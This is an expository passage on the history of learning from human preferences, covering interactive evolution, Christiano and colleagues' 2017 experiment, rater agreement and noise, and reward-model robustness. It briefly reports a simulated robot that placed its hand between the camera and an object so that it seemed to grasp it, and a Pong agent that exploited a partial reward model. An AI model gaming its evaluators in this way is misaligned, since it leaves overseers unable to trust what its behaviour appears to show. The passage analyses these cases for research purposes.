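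*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which extends the comparison to how well networks retain what they have learned, offers an explanation. Picbreeder favors networks in which small changes produce varied pictures that people find compelling, while gradient descent optimizes only for matching the target. Raters would learn almost nothing about this difference from seeing the two butterflies side by side, but they would probably notice it within a few generations of breeding from both, because one network's offspring would look like butterflies with different wings and the other's would look damaged.

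The comparison doesn't show whether the human raters made Picbreeder's networks tidier, because the two methods differ in several ways. Picbreeder networks started small and grew, changed by random mutation, were worked on by many users and had no fixed target, while gradient descent fitted its networks to a finished picture. Any of these differences could matter. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers would have to keep the growing networks and the mutations but let a program do the choosing. The networks trained by gradient descent also learned from a picture and not from human preferences, so they don't show what reward models do. Kumar and colleagues call the domain a toy one and write that they do not mean to argue that Picbreeder's search is superior.

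### Evidence of drift toward surface features

In one test, Secretan and colleagues removed human choice by breeding pictures through random selection, for about as many generations as Picbreeder users did. They looked only at the resulting pictures, which had structure but resembled nothing familiar. Users bred faces, fish, birds and landscapes, and the ten most frequent tags, which include "Face", "Eye", "Alien" and "Ghost", cover 14% of the collection. People steer toward things they recognize. They don't seem to reward complexity for its own sake, since a network's size had a correlation of only about 0.1 with its picture's rating.

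DarwinTunes, µTunes and Picbreeder had no purpose beyond winning people's approval, so a liking for faces or clear chords isn't necessarily a drift toward surface features. To demonstrate drift, an experiment would need a separate measure of quality that stays flat or falls while the ratings rise.

Another approach is to compare what people like with what merely catches their attention. *A Gaze-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm to Study Aesthetic Evaluation of Visual Symmetry* describes a search in which viewers' eye movements determine which patterns reproduce. In pilot runs, the researchers could deliberately steer such a search toward symmetrical or vertical patterns. If the same viewers also bred patterns by choosing them, the difference between the two results would show how much eye-catching features influence a search's direction.

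So far, the evidence of drift in interactive evolution is much weaker than the evidence of fatigue. It consists of one melody experiment with a single control, a disputed measure of chords, and Biles's informal account of licks that took over his solos. Başkent and colleagues' listeners showed little sign of drift, but their searches were short and their task had a right answer.

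## The 2017 experiment that trained agents on human comparisons

The documented link between interactive evolution and reward models is one clause in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Their survey of related work lists four papers on optimizing with human preferences outside reinforcement learning. One is the first Picbreeder paper, two more use interactive evolution, and the fourth tunes animations with a statistical model.

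Machwe and Parmee (2006), in *Introducing Machine Learning within an Interactive Evolutionary Design Environment*, tried to reduce the work of a designer who was rating bridges. A small neural network needed about 350 rated bridges to predict the designer's scores tolerably well. At ten bridges per generation, that takes 35 generations, which they admit defeats the purpose. A simpler method gave each new bridge the score of the most similar bridge the user had already rated, and let the user correct it. Over fifty runs, the share of scores that users corrected fell from about nine in ten at the start to one in twenty by generation six. Machwe and Parmee took this as evidence that the program had learned the user's taste, though a tired user also makes fewer corrections, and the bridges were becoming more alike.

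In the other paper, *Breeding a Diversity of Super Mario Behaviors* (2016), casual users bred Super Mario-playing programs by selecting the behavior they liked. These programs traveled as far as ones evolved with a conventional fitness formula.

The citations show that Christiano and colleagues knew of this work, but don't show that they used any of it. They don't cite Takagi's survey, GenJam or the active IGA, and they credit their method to other people.

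### Akrour's robots

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers by Riad Akrour and his co-workers. The approach goes back to *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011). The researchers wanted to train swarms of robots, for which an expert can neither write a reward formula nor demonstrate the right behavior. Instead, the robot demonstrates a behavior and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. A program fits a weighted sum to the rankings and uses it to find a promising new behavior for the robot to demonstrate.

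The program found new behaviors by evolution. For a robot in a maze, it tried seven variants in each of ten generations, so it used the weighted sum to help judge 70 candidates for every one the expert saw. The active IGA and TAU have much the same arrangement, in which a person keeps correcting a learned rater inside an evolutionary search. The robot reached the end of the maze after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's preferences directly. The "expert" was a rule that preferred whichever robot got closer to the goal or arrived sooner.

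The two papers that Christiano and colleagues name came later. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose demonstrations whose ranking would be most useful, and needed about 15 rankings to match a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. The preferences were again simulated. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) added a model of the user's mistakes.

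RLHF and IGA research seem to have reached similar designs more or less independently, rather than RLHF descending from IGAs by way of Akrour. Akrour and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, Brochu and colleagues were the first to investigate this kind of interactive learning, in 2007, but the active IGA had appeared two years earlier.

Christiano and colleagues inherited the cycle of asking for a comparison, refitting a model and optimizing against it. They replaced the weighted sum with neural networks and the evolutionary search with deep reinforcement learning. They also replaced whole demonstrations with short clips, an idea they took from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), who had tested it only on simulated raters. As a result, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group while using less than ten times as much human time.

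### Contractors at work

The experiment covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Contractors saw two clips of an agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which "better things happen". They could also declare a tie, or click "can't tell" to have the program discard the pair. They took three to five seconds to answer on average. Each robot task used 700 comparisons and each game used 5,500, so each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The agent kept training while the contractors answered, unlike an IGA, which has to wait for a rater to finish a screen.

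The contractors judged by instructions rather than by taste. For Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg, they were told to look first at whether the robot's center moved to the right, and to use height only as a tiebreaker. They had to play a game for five minutes before judging it. They were more like Başkent's listeners, whose question had a right answer, than like someone breeding vases.

The researchers also trained three behaviors for which no score existed, judging the agent's attempts themselves. One was a backflip, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip and found the result "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on comparisons. They were judging a behavior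 trained on their own preferences, but any IGA user would judge success in the same way.

### Human labels against synthetic ones

Every standard task had a true score that the agent couldn't see, so Christiano and colleagues could replace the contractors with a synthetic rater that always preferred the clip with the higher score. Hornby and Bongard had also tested TAU with such a rater, but Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with people as well. They could therefore measure how much worse the agents did when people made the comparisons.

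| Task | Result with human labels | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Most robot tasks | Between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient | None |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Clearly better than synthetic labels | Contractors had instructions to prefer a robot standing upright, which proved a useful hint |
| Most Atari games | Similar to synthetic labels or slightly worse | Mistakes, disagreement between contractors, or an uneven pace of labeling |
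| Qbert | Agent never got past the first level | Short clips of this game can be confusing |
| Enduro, a racing game | Better than training on the true score | Contractors rewarded any progress toward passing a car, while the score counts only cars passed |

On many of the games, human labels did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones, so 5,500 answers from people were as useful as roughly 3,300 perfect answers, which is a modest loss. Some of the differences may be luck, because each human result comes from a single run, whereas the synthetic results are averages of three or five. The three explanations for the games (mistakes, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling) are also guesses. The uneven pace is a problem because a burst of labels covers only what the agent is doing at that moment. To separate mistakes from disagreement, the researchers would have needed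 several contractors to judge the same pairs, and some contractors to judge the same pair twice.

In Ant and Enduro, people's judgments differed from the official score in a consistent direction, and this helped the agents. Such a difference is an error only if the goal is to match the official score.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap, with an average score of 75.5 using human labels and 78.6 using synthetic ones across seven robot datasets. Two datasets, both of a walking robot, account for the entire difference. On the other five, human labels gave a very slightly higher total score.

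### Comparisons, short clips and an ensemble

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Takagi's group had the same trouble with scores. The 2017 paper supports the choice with an experiment that used synthetic comparisons and exact synthetic scores, so it didn't test human consistency. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Neither was consistently better on the games.

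*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measured human feedback in minutes instead of number of questions. Each comparison took longer to make than a label, but after 20 minutes of feedback, agents trained on comparisons performed considerably better than one trained on sparse labels.

Clip length involves a similar trade-off. With very short clips, raters spend most of their time working out what is going on. Once clips are long enough, the time to judge one grows in proportion to its length. Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest length at which this was true. But shorter clips give raters less context, which probably hurt the results in Qbert. Lack of context had also troubled GenJam's mentors, who heard each measure as part of a longer solo.

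The formula for fitting the rewards adds up the reward of every moment in a clip, so it assumes that raters judge only what happens on screen. The instructions encouraged this by telling contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested how well people can be trained to judge as a formula assumes. Teaching them to judge by the total reward in a clip made their choices fit that assumption better, but the closer fit didn't guarantee a better reward model. The rewards learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly, and teaching people to judge by how far a behavior falls short of the best possible one gave better results.

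To guard against quirks in a small set of labels, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels, and averaged their scores. To choose which pairs of clips to show contractors, they drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Averaging helps when one model overrates a clip by accident, but it doesn't correct a bias the raters share, because all three models learn it.

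### Assuming that one answer in ten is random

The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for mistakes between two clips of similar quality, but it predicts almost none when one clip is far better. Real raters sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. If the formula gives clip A a probability of $P$, the adjusted prediction is

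$$P' = 0.9 \times P + 0.1 \times 0.5$$

A reward gap of 1 gives $P$ = 73%, so the adjusted prediction is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 71%. The adjustment keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

The adjustment matters most for surprising labels. Suppose the reward model scores A five points above B and a rater chooses B. The plain formula gives that choice a 0.7% chance, so training on the label shifts the scores strongly toward B. The adjusted formula gives it a 5.6% chance, nearly all of it from the allowance for random answers, so the label shifts the scores only about a ninth as much.

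Akrour and colleagues had made almost the opposite assumption in *Programming by Feedback*, where the user errs only when the values of two demonstrations differ by less than some unknown threshold. *Interactive Robot Education* also allows for an expert who loses interest because the behaviors shown are equally bad.

Assuming too much error also causes problems. When Akrour and colleagues had their program underestimate a simulated user's competence, it learned more slowly and showed less relevant demonstrations. These were harder to compare, so the user made more mistakes. Christiano and colleagues give no measurement to support their figure of 10%.

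Random choices by raters pull every preference toward an even split. The adjustment reverses this pull but does not correct systematic error. For example, the earlier raters valued length at half a point of reward, so they chose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. If one in ten of their choices is random, that rate falls to 61%. The plain formula would then infer a gap of 0.45, while the adjusted formula recovers the full 0.5, which makes the learned bias toward length slightly stronger.

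Researchers now often simulate both kinds of error. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests its method with raters whose labels flip at random and with "myopic" raters, who give too much weight to the end of a clip. Assuming a higher rate of random error would not correct for the myopic raters' bias.

### When the labels stop coming

Christiano and colleagues normally collected labels throughout training. For a robot task, they asked a quarter of the questions before the robot had learned anything, then asked at a gradually slower rate. In one test they collected every label at the start instead, and the results were poor. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

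This probably happened because the early clips came from an agent that could barely play, so the reward model learned only part of what matters in Pong, and training maximized that part. This looks like overoptimization, though the test didn't measure how the quality of play changed as the learned score rose.

The failure happened because the reward model had no labels for the kind of play that training later produced. Neither rater error nor a shortage of labels can explain it, since the labels in this test were synthetic and all correct, and the model had 5,000 of them instead of the usual 5,500. GP-Music carried the same risk because its network judged tunes without a listener. In TAU and the active IGA, the rater kept giving feedback, and Christiano and colleagues likewise concluded that feedback has to continue during training.

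For the games, they also fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 labels. Wang and Takagi's learned rater had also done better with recent scores, but there the raters' scale had shifted, while in the 2017 experiment the agent's behavior had changed. Discarding old labels would help with either problem, unless they contain information the new ones lack.

### A hand in front of an object

Fresh labels don't help if the rater can't see the problem. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which made it appear to be grasping it. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the two behaviors looked alike on flat video and both earned approval, and hovering in the right place is presumably easier than grasping.

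Anyone watching from that camera would tend to make the same mistake. More labels would have reinforced it, and neither using an ensemble nor allowing for random answers would have corrected it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. The account is an anecdote with an animation, and it doesn't include how often the behavior occurred or how many comparisons rewarded it.

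Picbreeder's visitors could hardly have made this mistake, because they only wanted a picture that looked like a butterfly. The robot's evaluators wanted something that the video didn't fully show, so they could approve behavior that only looked right.

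## How far annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Christiano and colleagues could check their contractors' choices against a game's official score. Summaries and advice have no such score, so researchers who collect preference labels for language models usually compare raters with one another. In OpenAI's early work on summaries and chat answers, two people chose the same answer about 73% of the time.

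This agreement rate measures how often different raters agree, but an IGA usually has only one rater, so IGA researchers worried about a person contradicting her own earlier judgements. Two raters can disagree about half of all answers even if each would make the same choices again next week.

### Agreement in OpenAI's early projects

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four texts. They made the same choice as the researchers 44% of the time when judging sentiment and 38% when judging summaries, compared with 25% by chance. An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which made it hard to tell how well a rater was doing.

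In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared pairs of summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers measured agreement by how often two people preferred the same summary, ignoring confidence and excluding comparisons in which either person was indifferent. Random choices would match half the time. On summaries from one of the models, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, and the researchers had kept only raters who agreed with them often enough in training.

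Agreement ranged from about 65% for the hardest comparisons and least proficient raters to 85% for the easiest comparisons and most proficient raters. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have raised agreement because one researcher had noticed a mistake that the others had missed, but colleagues also defer to each other.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the contractors who labeled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired to test whether the system also pleased other people, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had screened only the first group, partly for sensitivity to harmful content. The screening therefore doesn't seem to have raised agreement, and higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better raters.

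### Three situations that produce 75% agreement

Two raters who agree on 75% of pairs may simply be careless. Suppose every pair has a better answer that an attentive person always spots, but each rater independently tosses a coin on 29% of the pairs. Both are then attentive on 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, of the pairs. They always agree on those and agree half the time on the rest, which makes about 75% overall.

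Or the raters may be attentive, but half of the pairs contain two equally good answers. The raters would then agree on all the clear pairs (50% of the total) and, by choosing at random, on half of the rest (25%), which again gives 75% agreement.

Finally, raters may disagree because they want different things. If 85% of raters always prefer a direct answer and 15% always prefer a cautious one, two raters picked at random agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time.

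| | Careless raters | Close calls | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One person repeats her own choice | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| A majority vote of many raters | Finds the better answer | Is arbitrary for half the pairs | Overrules the same 15% of raters every time |

In the summarization project, the team collected three labels per comparison for part of the data and took the most common one, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters had disagreed only because they chose at random between equally good summaries, three labels would have been no better than one. If they had disagreed because of independent mistakes, using three labels would have raised agreement to about 78%, close to what the team found. But agreement would have risen just as much if raters had held different values, because at least two of the three would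 usually have shared the majority's values. Asking the same rater to repeat a comparison is a better way to tell carelessness from differing values.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistently people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about the participant, and the other was written without it. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better".

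The sample is small, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, and the difference between "much" and "slightly" could be chance. Some of the changes were not reversals, because participants could also say the second time that the answers were about the same. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, and an AI model had selected pairs with substantial differences. Differences in values between people can't explain the changes, because each person's choice was compared with their own choice three days earlier.

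Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in existing datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. The researchers suggest that this person had no real preference about a greeting but had to give a number anyway. Because these were ratings and not comparisons, some of the inconsistency may also come from the kind of shifting scale that Wang and Takagi tried to correct.

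In another dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of requests that had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

People can give much the same ratings again even when they disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Their own ratings were highly stable, but they agreed with each other much less about similarity in meaning, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, they were judging similarity, which is a different task from choosing the better answer.

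The clearest evidence of order effects on preferences comes from AI judges. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) swapped the order of the answers shown to three AI judges, and the judges reversed their choice on 45%, 25% and 24% of the pairs. Jha also notes that the human labels in MultiPref, a public dataset, favor the second answer by 1.78 to 1. That could be a human order effect, or certain models' answers may have appeared second more often.

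In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone else switches their choice. Fifty participants chose between AI answers and then explained their choices. The screen showed the rejected answer as the chosen one 200 times, and participants did not object in 91% of these cases. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

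This suggests that a written explanation is weak evidence of a careful choice. But it doesn't measure how often participants would repeat a choice, because the second screen showed them only one answer. If they had seen both again, they might well have chosen the same one as before.

### Experts, crowdworkers and differing tastes

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two people with relevant expertise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the pairs, not counting those where all preferences were slight. In another dataset, HelpSteer2, the figure was 24%. The 39% is less dramatic than it looks because four raters have more chances to disagree than two. Four of the careless raters from the example above would split on 47% of the pairs, although any two of them agree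 75% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements and classified their likely causes. The level of detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting to 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers to only 14% and 24%. Unclear requests were another common cause. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes.

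However, they inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, without asking the raters or having them judge the pairs again. Two answers usually differ in how detailed they are, so finding that difference in a pair doesn't prove that it caused the disagreement. The evidence would be stronger if the same raters kept choosing the more detailed answer.

Jha used MultiPref to compare experts with crowdworkers. To avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, the main analysis covered only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

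Random error alone could produce a figure of that size. Suppose every rater, expert or not, picks the better answer 80% of the time. Two experts are then both right on 64% of the pairs and both wrong on 4%, and so are two crowdworkers. On pairs where each group is unanimous, the two groups would pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. To show that expertise matters, Jha would need enough labels to compare two groups of crowdworkers in the same way.

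Expert and crowd labels gave the same ranking of the six models in MultiPref. Jha estimates, though, that with ten models there would be an 86% chance of at least one change in the ranking, because the differences between models would be smaller.

Agreement also depends on the question. Raters for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% about which was more harmless. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews research in which people's beliefs and identities influenced what language they labeled as toxic. Such traits may have less effect on whether people agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted how inconsistent a person was.

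Few datasets let researchers measure both how often annotators agree with each other and how often they repeat their own judgments. In PRISM, each participant rates a separate conversation, so researchers can't calculate how often two people agree. In most other preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice.

### Cycles in individual and group preferences

Comparisons can also contradict one another when no pair is repeated, as the cycles in the active IGA did. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured how often an AI judge's pairwise choices among three answers formed a cycle. The rates for three models ranged from 4.7% to 15.3%, compared with 25% for random choices. The rate for human raters of AI answers is much less clear. Many datasets contain only one pair per request, which can't form a cycle. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at once, and a ranking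 can't contain a cycle even if the same person would have produced one when comparing the answers in separate pairs.

Groups can have cyclic preferences even if every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three raters rank three answers like this:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

When two of three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, the majority preferences form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no reward model can represent such a cycle, whatever formula links its scores to choices. More careful raters would not help, because none of the annotators made a mistake.

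### Fatigue, deadlines and pay

Little direct evidence exists on how fatigue affects preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stress or strain may change what raters reward. They note that the available datasets usually don't record how long raters had been working, what breaks they took or how heavy their workload was. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from those who compare ordinary answers.

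The closest measurement comes from a different task. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels rose from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. Longer runs could mean that the raters had stopped paying attention, but they could also mean that one label was more common in the later texts. When labels appear in random order, the average run is 1.5 if three labels are equally common and 1.8 if one makes up 60% of the texts and the others 20% each.

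A company could measure fatigue in preference labeling by giving raters the same pairs early and late in a shift. MultiPref records how long each label took, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), so researchers could at least check whether quick judgements are less reliable. But a quick answer may also mean the choice was easy.

Many raters work under conditions that encourage haste. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's account of a woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini. Her time limit for reading, checking and rating answers of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so the time left for checking and rating fell from about 28 minutes to 13. Raters of an earlier Google chatbot told Fortune (2023) that an automatic system flagged them for working too slowly,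 which Google disputed.

Insecure work can also lead people to work too long. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, describes a woman whose first project for the company Mercor stopped two days after she started. When another offer came on a Sunday evening, she accepted and evaluated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, unclear evaluation criteria and inadequate training among the problems US data workers face. Unclear criteria can lower agreement even when annotators have plenty of time.

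A rater who earns a fixed amount per comparison can double her hourly pay by working twice as fast. RMB paid its student raters per annotation, while OpenAI's summarization project paid by the hour. The two projects had similar agreement rates, but their tasks were too different to isolate the effect of pay. Neither source measures how much worse labels become when raters hurry.

### Labels copied from an AI model

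Annotators can label a pair quickly by asking an AI model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had seen answers they believed an AI had written. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers used AI for writing tasks. These figures don't apply directly to preference labels, because choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one.

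Copying is also harder to detect in preference labels. The researchers in the survey mostly detected it from writing style and unusually fast completion, and a click contains no writing to examine. Copying can even make the data look better, because two people who copy the same model's choices agree 100% of the time.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a test for whether crowd workers copied their answers from an AI model in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They have a model answer the same questions and group the questions by its answer. Within the group where the model chose A, they check whether two workers' answers match more often on the same question than on two different ones. Workers who copied the model chose A every time in this group, so their answers match equally often in both cases and they score zero. Workers who read the questions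 tend to reject the model's choice on the same questions, so they score higher.

The method was good at finding simulated workers who copied the model or answered at random. It may miss workers who form an opinion first and then let the model change it.

That may happen even when no one intends to cheat. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled texts, some with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident and moved their labels toward the model's. A company that adds suggestions to reduce fatigue could therefore replace scattered human mistakes with the model's systematic ones.

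### How reward models respond to wrong labels

If all disagreement came from independent random mistakes, 73% agreement would mean that about one label in six was wrong, and 63% agreement would mean that about one in four was wrong. Researchers and raters agreed 63% of the time in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

A reward model can learn from noisy labels if it has enough of them. Suppose careful raters would prefer A to B by 60% to 40%, but a quarter of the labels are accidentally reversed. The split becomes 55% to 45%, which halves A's lead from 20 percentage points to 10. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the model needs four times as many labels to detect the smaller lead equally reliably.

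Experiments with artificial noise largely support this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered accuracy on a standard test from 84% to 76%. With only random labels, accuracy was 53%, close to chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated labels, a third of them reversed. The reward models followed the same mathematical trend as with perfect labels, though slightly less closely, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

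Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving at 16% reversed labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

Part of this effect is harmless, though Wu sees it as hidden damage. When raters seem less certain, the Bradley–Terry formula should predict smaller gaps between rewards. If every reward is half as large, engineers can halve $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model, and training will still optimize for the same behavior.

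In a more worrying test, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest gaps or those with the smallest. The reward model kept most of its signal when the clearest pairs were reversed, but lost nearly all of it when the closest were. Real mistakes probably cluster on close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex and ambiguous requests cause more disagreement, so evenly spread noise is a poor imitation of real mistakes. But Wu reversed all the close pairs, whereas a rater who can't tell two answers apart will be right about half the time, so close calls should do less harm in practice than in this test.

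Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and scored the choices with the model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half the labels reversed chose answers that were no better than random ones, yet its own scores for its choices kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. As with GP-Music's network, a higher score after a larger search is no evidence that the chosen item is better.

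More labels don't remove mistakes that raters share, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that shared working conditions could cause such mistakes. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, a sign that inconsistency doesn't only add random noise. The difference could be partly arithmetic, though, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

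### What the remedies achieve

Repeating labels reduces random error, but the money could be spent on new comparisons. The summarization team usually collected only one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible, although three labels were more reliable.

Removing doubtful labels often helps less than expected. The same team found that labels given with low confidence were less useful than others but still worth keeping, and that leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't help. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that selecting for agreement may leave mostly comparisons with superficial differences. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the requests, but they didn't test whether the remaining ratings would train a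 better reward model.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" choices for its reward model, which predicted 72.8% of them correctly. People repeated such choices only 74% of the time, so a perfect score was unattainable. If each choice matches a person's stable preference equally often in both sessions, that repeat rate means about 85% of the choices match it, and even a model that predicted every stable preference correctly would score only about 85%.

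Some methods repair the data instead of discarding it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and AI labels, and corrects labels that form cycles or gives them less weight. It reports agreement of 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone. As with the active IGA, some of this consistency may come from the program's corrections rather than from better judgements.

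Another approach is to estimate how reliable each rater is and give more weight to the more reliable ones. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated an average reliability of 0.65 for the raters in MultiPref, with most between 0.5 and 0.8. Most raters with very low scores had labeled too few pairs for a good estimate. *RE-PO* (2025) also learned a reliability score for each of the 227 raters, and models trained this way did better on a standard chatbot test than models trained with equal weights.

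These methods handle careless raters better than raters with different values. If 15% of raters consistently prefer cautious answers, a program that scores raters by agreement may classify them as unreliable and reduce their influence further. A repeat test could protect them, because they would make the same choices again.

If the disagreement is genuine, the model should represent it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes each label as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% to 40% split in the population corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4. That gap describes the population accurately, but a system that only maximizes the reward will always give the majority's answer.

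Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference for one answer when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when the training data included every individual label. They therefore trained models that predict a spread of opinions for each answer. An answer that everyone rates 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5, but the second has a much wider spread.

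The new models were better than standard reward models at telling divisive pairs from uncontroversial ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A chatbot could use such predictions to ask what the user wants before answering. But the researchers found that AI judges in chatbot tests penalized systems for asking, because the judges consistently picked a winner even where people disagreed.

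## Length and formatting in public votes on chatbots

The website Chatbot Arena has collected millions of votes, and a set that large is a good place to look for systematic error. The site opened in 2023, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how the Arena works. A visitor types a request and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor then votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. DarwinTunes also pooled public ratings, but nobody stood to gain from a popular sound loop, while AI companies advertise their Arena rank.

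### From votes to ratings

The Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, much as engineers do when training a reward model, but gives each chatbot one score for all its answers. It reports the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings. A 400-point lead on this scale means odds of about 10 to 1, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 20-point lead only about 53%.

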